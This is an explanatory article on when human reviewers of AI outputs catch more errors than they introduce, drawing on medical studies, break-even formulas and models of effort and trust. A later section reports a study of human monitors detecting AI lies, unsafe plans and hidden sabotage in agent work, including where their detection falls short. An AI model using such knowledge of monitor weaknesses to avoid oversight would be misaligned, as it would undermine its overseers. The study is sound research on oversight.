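# When a human in the loop improves or worsens an AI system's results: errors caught and errors introduced

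## What a human in the loop does, and what to compare it with

A human in the loop is a person who helps operate an automated system, usually by checking, approving or changing what it produces. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The person is usually there to catch the system's mistakes. But people make mistakes too, and Dinstein and Kim, writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warn that a reviewer can compound an AI's errors instead of reducing them. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2026) holds that how well oversight works depends heavily on how it is designed and implemented.

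During a colonoscopy, for example, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and finds a small growth. An AI system labels it on the screen as an adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or as something else, and the doctor accepts the label or decides otherwise. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) had 21 endoscopists judge 504 video clips of such growths, once without the AI's label and once, at least two weeks later, with it. Laboratory analysis of the tissue served as the *reference standard*, the independent judgement or later outcome used to determine which answers were right. Without a reference standard, nobody can tell whether a doctor who changed the AI's answer corrected an error or introduced one.

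Comparing the AI's output with the final decision sorts every case into one of four groups. The counts below come from *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026), which breaks down the decisions in seven medical studies. These include the colonoscopy study and one in which radiologists classified knee MRI scans with advice from a simulated AI.

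| Result | Colonoscopy | Knee MRI |
|---|---|---|
| Right output kept | 7,291 | 993 |
| Right output spoiled | 424 | 249 |
| Wrong output corrected | 1,199 | 203 |
| Wrong output left wrong | 1,666 | 103 |

The endoscopists corrected nearly three times as many AI outputs as they made wrong. The radiologists made more outputs wrong than they corrected, so the AI would have been more accurate on its own. The colonoscopy figures somewhat overstate how much the doctors helped, because about half of the outputs counted as AI errors were cases where the doctor found the AI undecided or did not notice its output, rather than cases where the AI gave a wrong label.

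Three rates describe a table like this. The *AI error rate* (e) is the share of cases the AI gets wrong on its own, which in the knee study was 306 of 1,548, or 20%. The *catch rate* (c) is the share of the AI's wrong cases that are right after the human acts, here 203 of 306, or 66%. The *introduction rate* (i) is the share of the AI's right cases that are wrong after the human acts, here 249 of 1,242, or 20%. The radiologists corrected two thirds of the AI's errors and made only a fifth of its right answers wrong, but the total number of right answers still fell because the AI had four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

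An *override* is a final decision that differs from the AI's output. The radiologists overrode the AI 452 times. Overriding a wrong output always corrects it if the question has only two possible answers. With more than two, a doctor can replace one wrong diagnosis with another, which still counts as an error left wrong.

The four groups do not show what the person would have answered unaided. In the knee study, the radiologists recorded their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's, so the cases can be broken down further. In 238 of the 249 spoiled cases, the radiologist started with the wrong answer and kept it despite the AI's correct advice. When the AI was wrong, in 306 cases, the radiologist's first answer was also wrong in 83. It was right in the other 223, but in 21 of those the radiologist switched to the AI's wrong answer. *Error overlap* is the extent to which the human and the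 AI are wrong on the same cases, and when it is large, the checker can contribute little.

Those 21 cases fit the pattern of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when available evidence shows it is wrong. Reverberi and colleagues use the term only for accepting false alarms and call accepting false reassurance "automation complacency", but the broader definition given here covers both.

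### Arrangements in use

"Human in the loop" can mean several different jobs. In the colonoscopy study, the AI suggests a label and the doctor then makes the final decision. Experimenters have studied this arrangement far more than any other. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, reviewed 106 experiments, and in more than 95% of the systems a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

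In other systems, the AI prepares a complete action, which goes ahead only if a person approves it. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, often ask their users for this approval, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that this blurs the line between user and overseer. A person who has only a veto can stop a wrong action but cannot supply the right one. Whether a veto counts as catching an error therefore depends on what happens next. Blocking a fraudulent payment needs no follow-up, but a patient whose wrong diagnosis is blocked still needs a correct one.

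A third possibility is that the system runs by itself while a person, commonly called a human *on* the loop, monitors it and steps in when something looks wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes this work as a cycle of monitoring, deciding and intervening, in which the person may decide to do nothing. In Baum and Laux's classification, which *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) summarises, a human in the loop is necessary for any output, while a human on the loop stands outside the normal chain of events and can prevent, modify or override its output. The difference matters most when the person is distracted. If an endoscopist who has to make the diagnosis stops paying attention, there may be no diagnosis, but if a monitor stops paying attention, the AI's output takes effect whether or not it is correct.

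Finally, the AI may decide some cases itself and pass others to a human under a rule called *deferral*. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) gives the example of an AI that processes most non-serious adverse-event reports alone and flags those with coding discrepancies, doubts about seriousness or cause, or content it cannot interpret. The human can neither catch nor introduce errors in reports they never see. The share of errors caught can therefore be high among the flagged reports but low across all reports, so a catch rate needs a stated denominator.

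Authors disagree on the labels. *AI and Human Oversight* files the adverse-event example under "on the loop", though the human there handles referred cases and does not watch a running process. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reserves "in the loop" for approving each decision and "on the loop" for monitoring and intervening on exceptions, and adds "over the loop" for a person who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. A person over the loop does not directly change individual cases. "Human in the loop" can also refer to people who supervise a model's training, which is different work. Asking who acts, when, and what happens if they do nothing is safer than relying on the label.

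### The three baselines

Testing whether a human in the loop helps requires measuring the accuracy of the human alone, the AI alone, and the team, meaning the two together in the arrangement under study. Ideally, all three are measured on the same cases and against the same reference standard. Vaccaro and colleagues use the term "human augmentation" when the team does better than the human alone, and "human–AI synergy" when it does better than either alone. Synergy is also called *complementarity*. A team can show augmentation without synergy if it does better than the human alone but no better than the AI alone.

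| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Classifying knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% |

The hotel and bird figures come from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an illustration. Both tasks used the same interface and pool of participants, and the AI was equally accurate in both. On hotel reviews, people scored 14 points higher with the AI than without it. A study that reported only those two scores could fairly say that the AI helped its users, but it would miss that the AI alone scored 4 points higher than the team. On birds, where people were better than the AI to begin with, the team beat both. The knee study resembles the hotel task but with smaller gaps, as the team scored one point above the radiologists and three below the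 AI.

The comparison that matters depends on the available alternatives. A clinic that has doctors and is considering buying an AI can reasonably start by comparing doctors using the AI with doctors working alone. A company that already has a working AI and pays people to check its output needs to compare the checked output with that of the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues accept the human baseline where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. That seems right for choosing a system, but a gain over the human alone does not show that checking removes more errors than it adds. A person who copied every output of an AI more accurate than they are would produce such a gain without catching any errors.

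Most experiments cannot show whether adding a human improves an AI's results, because they did not test the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated review of experiments with generative AI, collected 1,955 comparisons between human-AI teams and humans alone. Only 171 of these also included the AI alone. On average, the teams did better than the humans alone, but in those 171 comparisons they did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone.

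Even when researchers measure the AI on its own, they have to decide what counts as its answer. In the colonoscopy study, the doctors were right 76.8% of the time without the AI's label and 80.2% with it. The AI's own accuracy was 84.9% excluding cases where the doctors found it undecided or did not notice its output, and 72.9% counting all those cases as errors. When a computer program read the AI's output in place of the doctors, the two figures were 84.5% and 79.3%. Reverberi and colleagues conclude that doctors using the AI outperformed both the doctors alone and the AI alone, but this holds only if undecided outputs count as errors.

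An AI working alone would have to classify every growth, which is a reason to count its undecided cases as wrong, but some of its guesses would be right. A coin toss on those cases would raise the AI's 72.9% to about 80%, level with the team. The doctors' baseline also included some help from the AI, which drew a box around each growth even in the session without labels.

### Meehl and the broken leg

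The question is much older than current AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book comparing clinical prediction, in which a professional uses judgement to make a forecast from information about a person, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines the information. Grove (2005), in *Clinical versus statistical prediction*, credits Meehl with making this comparison central to applied psychology and reports his early conclusion that the literature strongly favoured the statistical method.

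Later work mostly agreed. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces a 1996 preface in which Meehl cites 136 studies, no more than 5% of which favoured the clinician. Most of this evidence compares the human alone with the formula alone. But according to Pollock's notes, Meehl's 1954 book also covered counsellors who could see the formula's prediction, and they tended to do worse than the formula.

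Meehl also described when a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a high probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but somebody knows that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula does not include broken legs because they are too rare, so anyone who knows about the injury should ignore the prediction. A *broken-leg case* is one in which a person knows a decisive fact that the formula lacks. Such cases remain the best argument for giving a human the power to override.

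Campagner and colleagues turn the idea into a formal requirement that the human be right in some cases where the algorithm misses a condition and in some where it raises a false alarm. Most pairs of a competent person and an imperfect AI will meet this requirement. It is harder for the person to tell when they are right to disagree with the AI. When the radiologists in the knee study kept their own reading against the AI's, they were right in 202 cases and wrong in 238.

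The matter became a public dispute in medicine in August 2026, when Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argued that humans who stay in the loop to correct an AI's errors are likely to make its performance worse. Their opinion piece, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, appeared in the medical journal JAMA. The American Medical Association took the opposite side in a new framework on the physician's role, and its chief executive, John Whyte, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that physicians have to be in the loop.

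## Comparing errors caught with errors introduced

Emanuel and the American Medical Association could each be right about a different system. Whether a human raises or lowers the final error rate can be calculated from the AI's error rate (e), the catch rate (c) and the introduction rate (i).

### The break-even point

The team's errors are the AI errors that the human leaves in place, which make up e(1 − c) of all cases, and the right answers that the human spoils, which make up (1 − e)i. Together they give the team's error rate:

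team error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)i

For the knee MRI study, this comes to 0.198 × 0.337 + 0.802 × 0.200, or 22.7%, compared with 19.8% for the AI alone.

Without a human, the error rate is simply e. The human therefore lowers it only if

c × e > i × (1 − e)

The left side is the share of all cases in which the human catches an error, and the right side is the share in which they introduce one. A better AI produces more right outputs for each wrong one, so the introduction rate has to be lower. The table shows the highest rate at which the team does no worse than the AI alone.

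| AI error rate | Right outputs for each wrong one | Highest tolerable i if c = 50% | Highest tolerable i if c = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.05% | 0.1% |

If the AI is wrong once in a thousand cases, a person who catches half of its errors makes the results worse overall if they also change more than about one in 2,000 right answers to wrong ones. Even for someone who catches every error, the limit is about one in 1,000.

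By the same condition, a person stops being useful when the AI's error rate falls to i/(c + i). Someone who catches 50% of errors (c) and spoils 2% of right answers (i) breaks even at an AI error rate of 3.8%. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, this person cuts the error rate to 11.6%, but if it is wrong 1% of the time, they raise it to about 2.5%.

For yes-or-no decisions, every override either corrects an error or introduces one, so the human helps only if more than half of their overrides are right. If an AI is wrong in 5% of 1,000 cases and a person overrides 100 of its outputs at random, about 5 overrides will correct an error and 95 will introduce one. To break even, the person would need to correct 50 errors with those 100 overrides, ten times as many as expected by chance. The radiologists in the knee study did much better than chance, but only 203 of their 452 overrides (45%) were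 right.

A checker who introduces more errors than they catch can become useful only by choosing better which outputs to override. If they override half as often but choose no better, c and i both halve, so the net harm halves but remains. Likewise, a checker whose overrides help will help less if they make fewer of them. General advice to trust the AI more, or less, can therefore change the size of the effect but not whether it is helpful or harmful.

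The "more than half" rule is too strict for questions with more than two possible answers, because swapping one wrong answer for another leaves the error rate unchanged. Overrides reduce errors as long as corrections outnumber introduced errors. Suppose that out of 100 overrides, 40 correct an error, 30 introduce one and 30 swap one wrong answer for another. Only 40% of the overrides are right, yet the team makes ten fewer errors than the AI alone. In *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023), heart specialists and trainees wrote their diagnoses of electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) as free text, so they could reject a wrong diagnosis and still write another wrong one.

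### When the AI improves

The break-even table keeps the catch rate fixed as the AI improves, but a better AI may lead people to check less carefully. According to research by Cachon, described in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, workers realize that a careful review of an AI that is usually right will probably find nothing, so they put in less effort, and motivating them becomes expensive for the firm. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua formally models the tradeoff a firm faces between the quality of the AI and the effort of the people overseeing it.

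Reduced effort is not always a mistake. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks for exactly as long as is worthwhile. Each extra minute of checking raises the chance of finding an error, but by less than the minute before. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it loses 600 minutes later. Lijo's formulas imply the following behaviour.

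| AI error rate | Time spent checking | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 minutes | 96% |
| 5% | 9 minutes | 83% |
| 1% | under 1 minute | 15% |
| below 0.85% | none | 0% |

As the AI improves, the work gets faster, but the share of finished work that contains an error stays at 0.85% until the worker stops checking altogether. In the model, the worker's repairs are always correct and checking never spoils a right answer. If checking also introduced errors, it would stop being worthwhile at a higher AI error rate.

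The errors that remain may also be harder to spot. As an AI improves, it often stops making obvious mistakes first. The rest may be in cases that people find difficult too, so the overlap between its errors and theirs can grow. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) proves that a more capable AI can also make the team less accurate, depending on how much its evidence duplicates the human's and how the human combines the two. Of the two older language models the paper examines, the stronger, GPT-4o, did better alone than the team did. The weaker, Llama-3.1-8b, was close to the point where the AI alone and the team do equally well.

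The introduction rate may fall too, because people tend to overrule an AI less when they see that it is usually right, but it may not fall fast enough. If the AI error rate drops from 5% to 1% and the catch rate stays at 50%, the highest tolerable introduction rate drops to about a fifth of what it was. If the catch rate also drops, the limit is lower still. A person who never overrules the AI catches no errors and introduces none, so the organisation is paying for a review that changes nothing. Because both rates can change as the AI improves, rates measured with one version may be wrong for the next.

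### Harm and the cost of review

So far, every error has counted the same. *Keeping an Eye on AI* defines effective oversight as reducing both how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and includes the risks that human intervention introduces. To take account of severity, weight each side of the comparison by its average harm and subtract the cost of review. The net benefit per case is then

(c × e × harm of a caught error) − (i × (1 − e) × harm of an introduced error) − cost of review

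where the harm of a caught error is the harm it would have done if nobody had caught it.

Suppose an AI handles 10,000 cases and is wrong in 1% of them, and a reviewer has a catch rate of 50% and an introduction rate of 1%. The reviewer catches 50 of the 100 errors but introduces errors into 99 of the 9,900 correct outputs, so the total rises from 100 to 149. But if an introduced error costs €1,000 and a caught one would have cost €5,000, the reviewer prevents €250,000 of harm and causes €99,000. The net gain is €151,000, so the review is worth having if it costs less than about €15 per case.

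In this example, the reviewer reduces harm as long as a caught error is, on average, at least twice as harmful as an introduced one. People who disagree about the exact harms may still agree on whether that condition is met. Lijo recommends a similar approach for judging tools that save time. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with.

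The harm on the left side has to be the average for the errors the reviewer catches, which may differ from the average for all the AI's errors. A reviewer who corrects spelling mistakes in medical letters but overlooks wrong doses can have a high catch rate and prevent little harm. Harm also depends on the direction of an error, so two doctors can introduce the same number of errors and do very different amounts of harm. In the colonoscopy study, the experienced doctors were more likely than the inexperienced ones to accept a wrong "adenoma" label. Reverberi and colleagues consider this prudent, since the experts seemed to prefer a false alarm to missing a growth that could become cancer. Replacing one wrong diagnosis with another can also change the harm, if one of them leads to a more dangerous treatment.

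It is also possible to apply the calculation to a single output. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) does this for fields that an AI reads from financial documents. If the AI's reading is right with probability q, an error costs L, a review costs k, and the field is still wrong after review with probability r, then review lowers the expected loss only if

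q < 1 − r − k/L

For instance, if an error costs €200, a review costs €2 and 3% of reviewed fields are still wrong, review is worthwhile for fields where the AI has less than a 96% chance of being right. Between 96% and 97%, review removes some errors but costs more than it saves. Above 97%, it adds errors and would be a mistake even if it were free. Raising the cost of an error to €2,000 moves the threshold from 96% to 96.9%, so using a single threshold for every field will generally be wrong.

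The error rate after review, r, includes both errors the reviewer missed and errors they introduced. It usually depends on how reliable the AI's output was, although the rule treats it as fixed. A reviewer who catches 50% of errors and introduces errors into 2% of correct fields leaves 11.6% of fields wrong where the AI is right 80% of the time, and 4.4% where it is right 95% of the time. Using one average r for both would lead to wrong decisions about which fields to review.

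### Seven medical studies

Campagner and colleagues make the same comparison using the cases where the human's first answer and the AI's answer disagreed. *Human Correction* holds if the AI was wrong more often than right in those cases where the final decision matched the human's first answer. *Algorithmic Correction* holds if the human's first answer was wrong more often than right in those where the final decision matched the AI's answer.

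When the radiologists in the knee study disagreed with the AI and kept their own reading, they were wrong more often than right, so Human Correction did not hold. They switched to the AI's reading 67 times, and 46 of those switches were correct, so Algorithmic Correction held.

The paper's Proposition 2 covers teams in which the AI is more accurate than the human and the final decision never departs from an answer on which the two agree. Such a team beats both its members if and only if Human Correction holds. People in these teams depart from the AI's answer only when they disagreed with it from the start, so every error they catch or introduce comes from choosing their own answer over the AI's. Human Correction then means that they catch more errors than they introduce, which is the break-even condition again. A team that beats the AI also beats the human, because the AI is the more accurate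 of the two.

Theorem 4 covers the remaining cases, in which people sometimes abandon an answer they shared with the AI. It gives two inequalities that must both hold for complementarity. Rearranged, the first requires more caught errors than introduced ones, and the second requires the final decisions to be right more often than the human's first answers. The theorem therefore restates what complementarity means and cannot be used to predict where it will occur, but it helps show where a gain comes from. In a study of spinal X-rays, when doctors kept their own answer over the AI's, they were right 45 times and wrong 9 times, a gain of 36. When they abandoned an answer they shared with the AI, they were right 10 times and wrong 16 times, a loss of 6, so overall the team made 30 fewer errors than the AI.

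The paper publishes the counts for seven studies, which is enough to calculate the rates for each.

| Study | e | c | i | Highest tolerable i | Team error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 19.8% | 66.3% | 20.0% | 16.3% | 22.7% |
| ECG | 30.0% | 28.6% | 17.3% | 12.2% | 33.6% |
| Gut bleeding | 16.5% | 48.6% | 16.3% | 9.6% | 22.1% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 19.2% | 39.4% | 9.9% | 9.4% | 19.7% |
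| Spinal X-rays | 22.2% | 85.9% | 11.2% | 24.6% | 11.8% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 20.0% | 62.8% | 10.4% | 15.7% | 15.8% |
| Colonoscopy | 27.1% | 41.8% | 5.5% | 15.5% | 19.8% |

In the first four studies, the introduction rate was above the tolerable limit and the team did worse than the AI alone. In the last three, it was below the limit and the team beat both the AI and the clinicians. The difference for small-bowel inflammation was only 21 extra errors in 4,480 decisions, which could easily be chance.

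The catch rate alone would have been a poor guide to whether human review improved the results. The endoscopists caught a smaller share of the AI's errors than the radiologists reading knee scans did, but they improved the results because they changed far fewer of its right answers to wrong ones. If the radiologists had caught and introduced errors at the endoscopists' rates, the error rate on the knee scans would have fallen from 19.8% to about 15.9%.

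The clinicians in all seven studies answered before they saw the AI's output. Across these studies, as in the knee study, most of the introduced errors (1,944 of 2,222, or 87%) were wrong first answers that the clinician kept. A reviewer who sees the AI's output first, and only has to approve it, could introduce errors at a very different rate.

The colonoscopy study is a partial exception. The doctors' first answers came from a separate, earlier session, so some apparent changes of mind may just be a doctor judging the same clip differently the second time. In 173 of the 424 introduced errors, the doctor's earlier answer and the AI's answer had both been right.

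Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, whose answers the researchers had prepared. Only the spinal X-ray and colonoscopy studies used a real one, and in both the team did better than the AI. Two studies are too few to show that using a real AI made the difference, but it plausibly could. A real AI can give its users signs of how confident it is, which a simulated AI that shows only a finished label does not. In the colonoscopy study, the AI's label could change from one video frame to the next, and the doctors treated a steady label as a sign of confidence. When they had disagreed with the AI, they adopted its label 89% of the time if it seemed very confident and 28% of the time if it seemed very unsure. Their impressions were a useful guide, because the AI was correct in 91% of the cases where it seemed very confident and 67% of those where it seemed very unsure.

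The reported sample sizes also don't match the numbers of decisions. The paper describes the X-ray study as 7 doctors reading 12 images, which would give 84 decisions, but its table contains 288. That matches the 16 doctors and 18 images that *Five Degrees of Separation*, by Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, reports for the X-ray study. The ECG study had 21 readers and 20 cases but 840 decisions, twice as many as expected, probably because the readers answered once after seeing the AI's diagnosis and again after seeing its explanation. If so, the ECG results rest on fewer than 840 independent decisions.

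### The dominance trap

Campagner and colleagues point out that in all four studies where the team failed to beat the AI, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians and Human Correction failed. They call this a "dominance trap". They think a strong AI can lead people to rely on it so much that they stop correcting its errors.

The failure of Human Correction cannot be evidence for this, because it almost restates the finding that the team did not beat the AI. Proposition 2 implies that Human Correction must fail if the AI is better than the human, the team does not beat the AI, and people keep the answers they share with the AI. In these four studies people nearly always kept those answers, with 83 exceptions in 12,017 decisions.

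The counts provide a rough test of the claim that people relied on the AI too much. If they did, clinicians in the first four studies should often have given up a correct answer when the AI was wrong.

| Study | Kept a right first answer when the AI was wrong | Kept a wrong first answer when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 91% | 84% |
| ECG | 86% | 59% |
| Gut bleeding | 85% | 63% |
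| Small-bowel inflammation | 85% | 66% |
| Spinal X-rays | 90% | 19% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 78% | 66% |
| Colonoscopy | 64% | 23% |

Clinicians in the four unsuccessful studies kept 85% to 91% of their right answers, a higher share than in the colitis and colonoscopy studies, where the teams succeeded. But they also kept most of their wrong answers when the AI was right, so they seem to have relied on the AI too little.

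If the AI had never led anyone to abandon a right answer, the radiologists reading knee scans would have caught 224 errors instead of 203, but they introduced 249. The ECG readers would have caught 84 and introduced 102, and in the bleeding study the figures would have been 489 and 702. All three teams would still have done worse than the AI, so the errors they introduced were enough to explain their failure. Only the small-bowel team would have done better than the AI, with 400 errors caught and 360 introduced.

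The colitis study shows that keeping wrong answers does less damage when people have fewer of them to begin with. Its clinicians kept their wrong answers about as often as clinicians in the bleeding study did, but their first answers were right 83% of the time, compared with 73%.

The evidence supports a simpler version of the dominance trap. A more accurate AI gives people fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to wrongly change, so the same behaviour that improves a weak AI's results can worsen a strong one's. This follows from the break-even formula, even if people do not become complacent. In the four unsuccessful studies, the AI was 3 to 11 percentage points more accurate than the clinicians. In the three successful ones, the clinicians were 1 to 4 points more accurate than the AI, although in the colonoscopy study this depends on counting the AI's undecided outputs as errors.

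None of the seven studies gave similar clinicians AIs of different accuracy, which would be needed to show that a stronger AI makes people correct it less. Two did vary the order in which people saw the AI's answer. According to *Five Degrees of Separation*, radiologists who saw the AI's answer first were right on 84% of knee scans, compared with 80% for the AI alone. ECG readers who saw it first were right 82% of the time, compared with 70% for the AI. When clinicians had to answer before seeing the AI's output, the radiologists scored 77% and the ECG readers 66%. The AI was equally accurate in both arrangements, so its higher accuracy cannot alone explain why the clinicians who answered first failed to beat it.

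The knee scores in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* suggest that the AI's explanations also contributed to the poor overall result, although the comparisons between individual arrangements were not statistically significant. The paper splits the scores by whether the AI's answer came with a heat map showing which parts of the scan had influenced it. Among radiologists who answered first, those with less expertise scored 84% without the map and 73% with it, and those with more expertise scored 85% and 80%.

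These results also cast doubt on one of the remedies that Campagner and colleagues propose. To keep people from relying on the AI too much, they suggest requiring users to give their own judgement before they see its advice, but the clinicians in all four unsuccessful studies did give their judgement first.

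## When a team beats both the human and the AI

A team that chooses between a human's answer and an AI's can beat both only if each is sometimes right where the other is wrong. Accuracy figures alone do not show how often that happens. In both pairs in this table, the human is right in 70 of 100 cases and the AI in 80, but the pairs differ in how many cases both get wrong.

| Result | High-overlap pair | Low-overlap pair |
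|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 56 |
| Only the human right | 0 | 14 |
| Only the AI right | 10 | 24 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 6 |

In the high-overlap pair, the human is wrong in every case that the AI gets wrong, so a person choosing between their answers cannot get more than the AI's 80 right. In the low-overlap pair, a person who picks a right answer whenever either side gives one gets 94 right.

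Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call the share of cases in which only the human is right the *opportunity*, and the share in which only the AI is right the *risk*. A perfect chooser's accuracy equals the AI's accuracy plus the opportunity, or equivalently the human's accuracy plus the risk. Its gain over the more accurate of the human and the AI is therefore the smaller of the opportunity and the risk, which is 14 points for the low-overlap pair.

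The link with error overlap is exact:

opportunity = (human accuracy × AI error rate) − excess overlap

Excess overlap is the share of cases that both the human and the AI get wrong, minus the share they would both get wrong if their errors were unrelated. Here, unrelated errors would coincide in 30% × 20% = 6% of cases. The low-overlap pair has a 6% overlap, so its excess is zero. The high-overlap pair has an excess of 14 points, which eliminates the entire opportunity.

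Opportunity and risk compare the human's and the AI's separate answers, while the catch and introduction rates describe the result after those answers are combined. In the knee MRI study, the radiologists' first answers gave an opportunity of 14.4% and a risk of 18.3%. Someone who always picked the correct answer when either the radiologist or the AI had given it would have been right on 94.6% of the scans, 14 points more than the AI alone. The actual team scored 3 points less than the AI.

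### Opportunity in AI oversight tasks

Shi and colleagues measured opportunity on tasks that resemble checking an AI for safety, such as spotting dangerous steps in a plan, lies in a conversation or hidden sabotage in an agent's work. They took 3,957 items from 8 datasets and recruited 416 people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each item received nine human judgements, three without AI help and three with each of two kinds of help, for a total of 35,613. They treated the most common answer among three raters as a committee's answer.

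Sonnet, one of Anthropic's Claude models, was right on 65.3% of the items and the unaided committees on 62.5%. Only the committee was right on 12.7%, and only Sonnet on 15.5%, so always choosing correctly between their answers would have given 78.0% accuracy. If their errors had been unrelated, only the committee would have been right on about 22% of the items. Human and AI errors therefore overlapped a good deal, but they left room for a large gain. The results for Google's Gemini were similar, with only the committee right on 13.2% of the items and an accuracy of 76.6% under perfect choice.

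A second AI would have been a worse partner for either model than the humans were. Human and AI errors had a correlation of 0.41, while Sonnet's and Gemini's errors had a correlation of 0.60, on a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. Someone who always picked the correct answer when either partner had it would have scored 78% to 79% on the test items by choosing between the humans and either model, compared with 75% by choosing between the two models.

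These figures come from tasks chosen to leave room for improvement. The researchers used only tasks on which their screening model scored below 70%. They rejected one dataset on hidden flaws in code because the model already scored 95.8%, which left at most 4.2 percentage points to gain. The raters were not specialists in the subjects they judged.

#### What happened when the AI helped

For the first kind of help, Sonnet gave the raters three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. For the second, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, filled in those where its confidence was high and left the rest to the raters. The ceilings in the last column follow from the published rates.

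| Help | Accuracy on all items | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Accuracy where the model was right | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points | 78% → 72% |
| Smaller questions (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points | 77% → 71% |

Gemini's help made the committees 2 points more accurate overall, but the best possible result from combining their answers with Gemini's was about 5 points lower than when the committees worked without help. Raters who had help agreed with Gemini more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

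Raters often passed over the right answer even when it was on the screen. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another of its three answers was right, only 11% of the raters who picked one of the three chose the right one in the lie-detection task. In a task about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred, 16% did. Gemini's version often left little for the human to add. On questions about different cultures, it had already filled in 96% of the smaller questions.

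In one dataset, committees with help were more accurate on safe plans but recognised fewer of the detailed unsafe ones. Unaided committees recognised 89.7% of those unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% or 84.9% with help. Somebody who monitors an AI agent would usually prefer to catch more unsafe plans, even if that meant misjudging more safe ones.

This comparison is observational. The researchers collected the helped and unaided ratings in separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Each kind of help also used a different model, and the helping models could not search the web, although the scoring models could on two factual datasets. On the culture questions, the data-cleaning software at first discarded 26% of the unaided ratings because of how people had typed them, but almost none of the ratings made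 with Gemini's help. This difference alone produced most of the apparent benefit of the help on that dataset.

#### What happened when a program chose

A program can collect the person's answer and the AI's answer separately and pick one, instead of showing the person the AI's answer. Shi and colleagues tried 260 set-ups, which differed in the dataset, the AI, the kind of help and the way of measuring confidence. For each set-up they tested several rules, such as following whichever side was more confident. Even when they counted only the rule that did best on the test items, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI.

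The program had only weak signs of whether Sonnet or the unaided committee was right. Exactly one of them was right on 28.2% of the items. Always following Sonnet gets 55% of those right, so a program only had to choose correctly more often than that to beat Sonnet. If one picks one of Sonnet's right answers and one of its wrong answers at random, its stated confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time. The figure was 68% for Gemini's confidence and 64% for the level of agreement within the committee, compared with 50% by chance.

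The researchers also had a language model read each question and decide who should answer it, using rules drawn from an earlier study of human and AI strengths. Its choices scored about 1 point below the AI alone and 15 points below a perfect chooser. The rules apparently did not carry over to the new tasks.

### Knowing whom to trust, and when

Two theoretical papers help explain why a large opportunity can go unused. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) gives the example of doctors who grade a disease from 0 to 5. On average, the doctors are off by 0.75 grades and the AI by 0.5. Patients come in two equally common types. The doctor's weight is how much the team's error follows the doctor's error rather than the AI's.

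| Scenario | Error on type 1 (doctor, AI) | Error on type 2 (doctor, AI) | Doctor's weight (type 1, type 2) | Team's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced trust | 1.00, 0.35 | 0.50, 0.65 | 90%, 10% | 0.79 |
| Better trust | 1.00, 0.35 | 0.50, 0.65 | 25%, 75% | 0.53 |
| Better trust, bigger differences | 1.15, 0.20 | 0.35, 0.80 | 25%, 75% | 0.45 |

The doctor's average error and the AI's each stay the same across the three rows, but the team does worse than both in the first, lands between them in the second and beats both in the third. Trusting whichever was right more often was not enough to beat both in the second row, but it was in the third, where the doctor and the AI had more clearly different strengths.

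Donahue and colleagues prove that a team cannot beat both its members if one of them is at least as good as the other on every type of case, or if the human gives their own judgement the same weight on every type. A fixed rule such as "trust the AI 70%" therefore cannot produce a team that beats both, whatever the percentage. When the AI is better on average, their general condition for beating both amounts to the break-even rule: the human's influence must remove more error where the human is better than it adds where the AI is better.

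The doctor and the AI may find the same cases hard. For example, both do worse on type 1 if the doctor's errors are 1.48 grades on type 1 and 0.02 on type 2, and the AI's are 0.53 and 0.47. With the weights from the third row, the team's average error is still 0.45.

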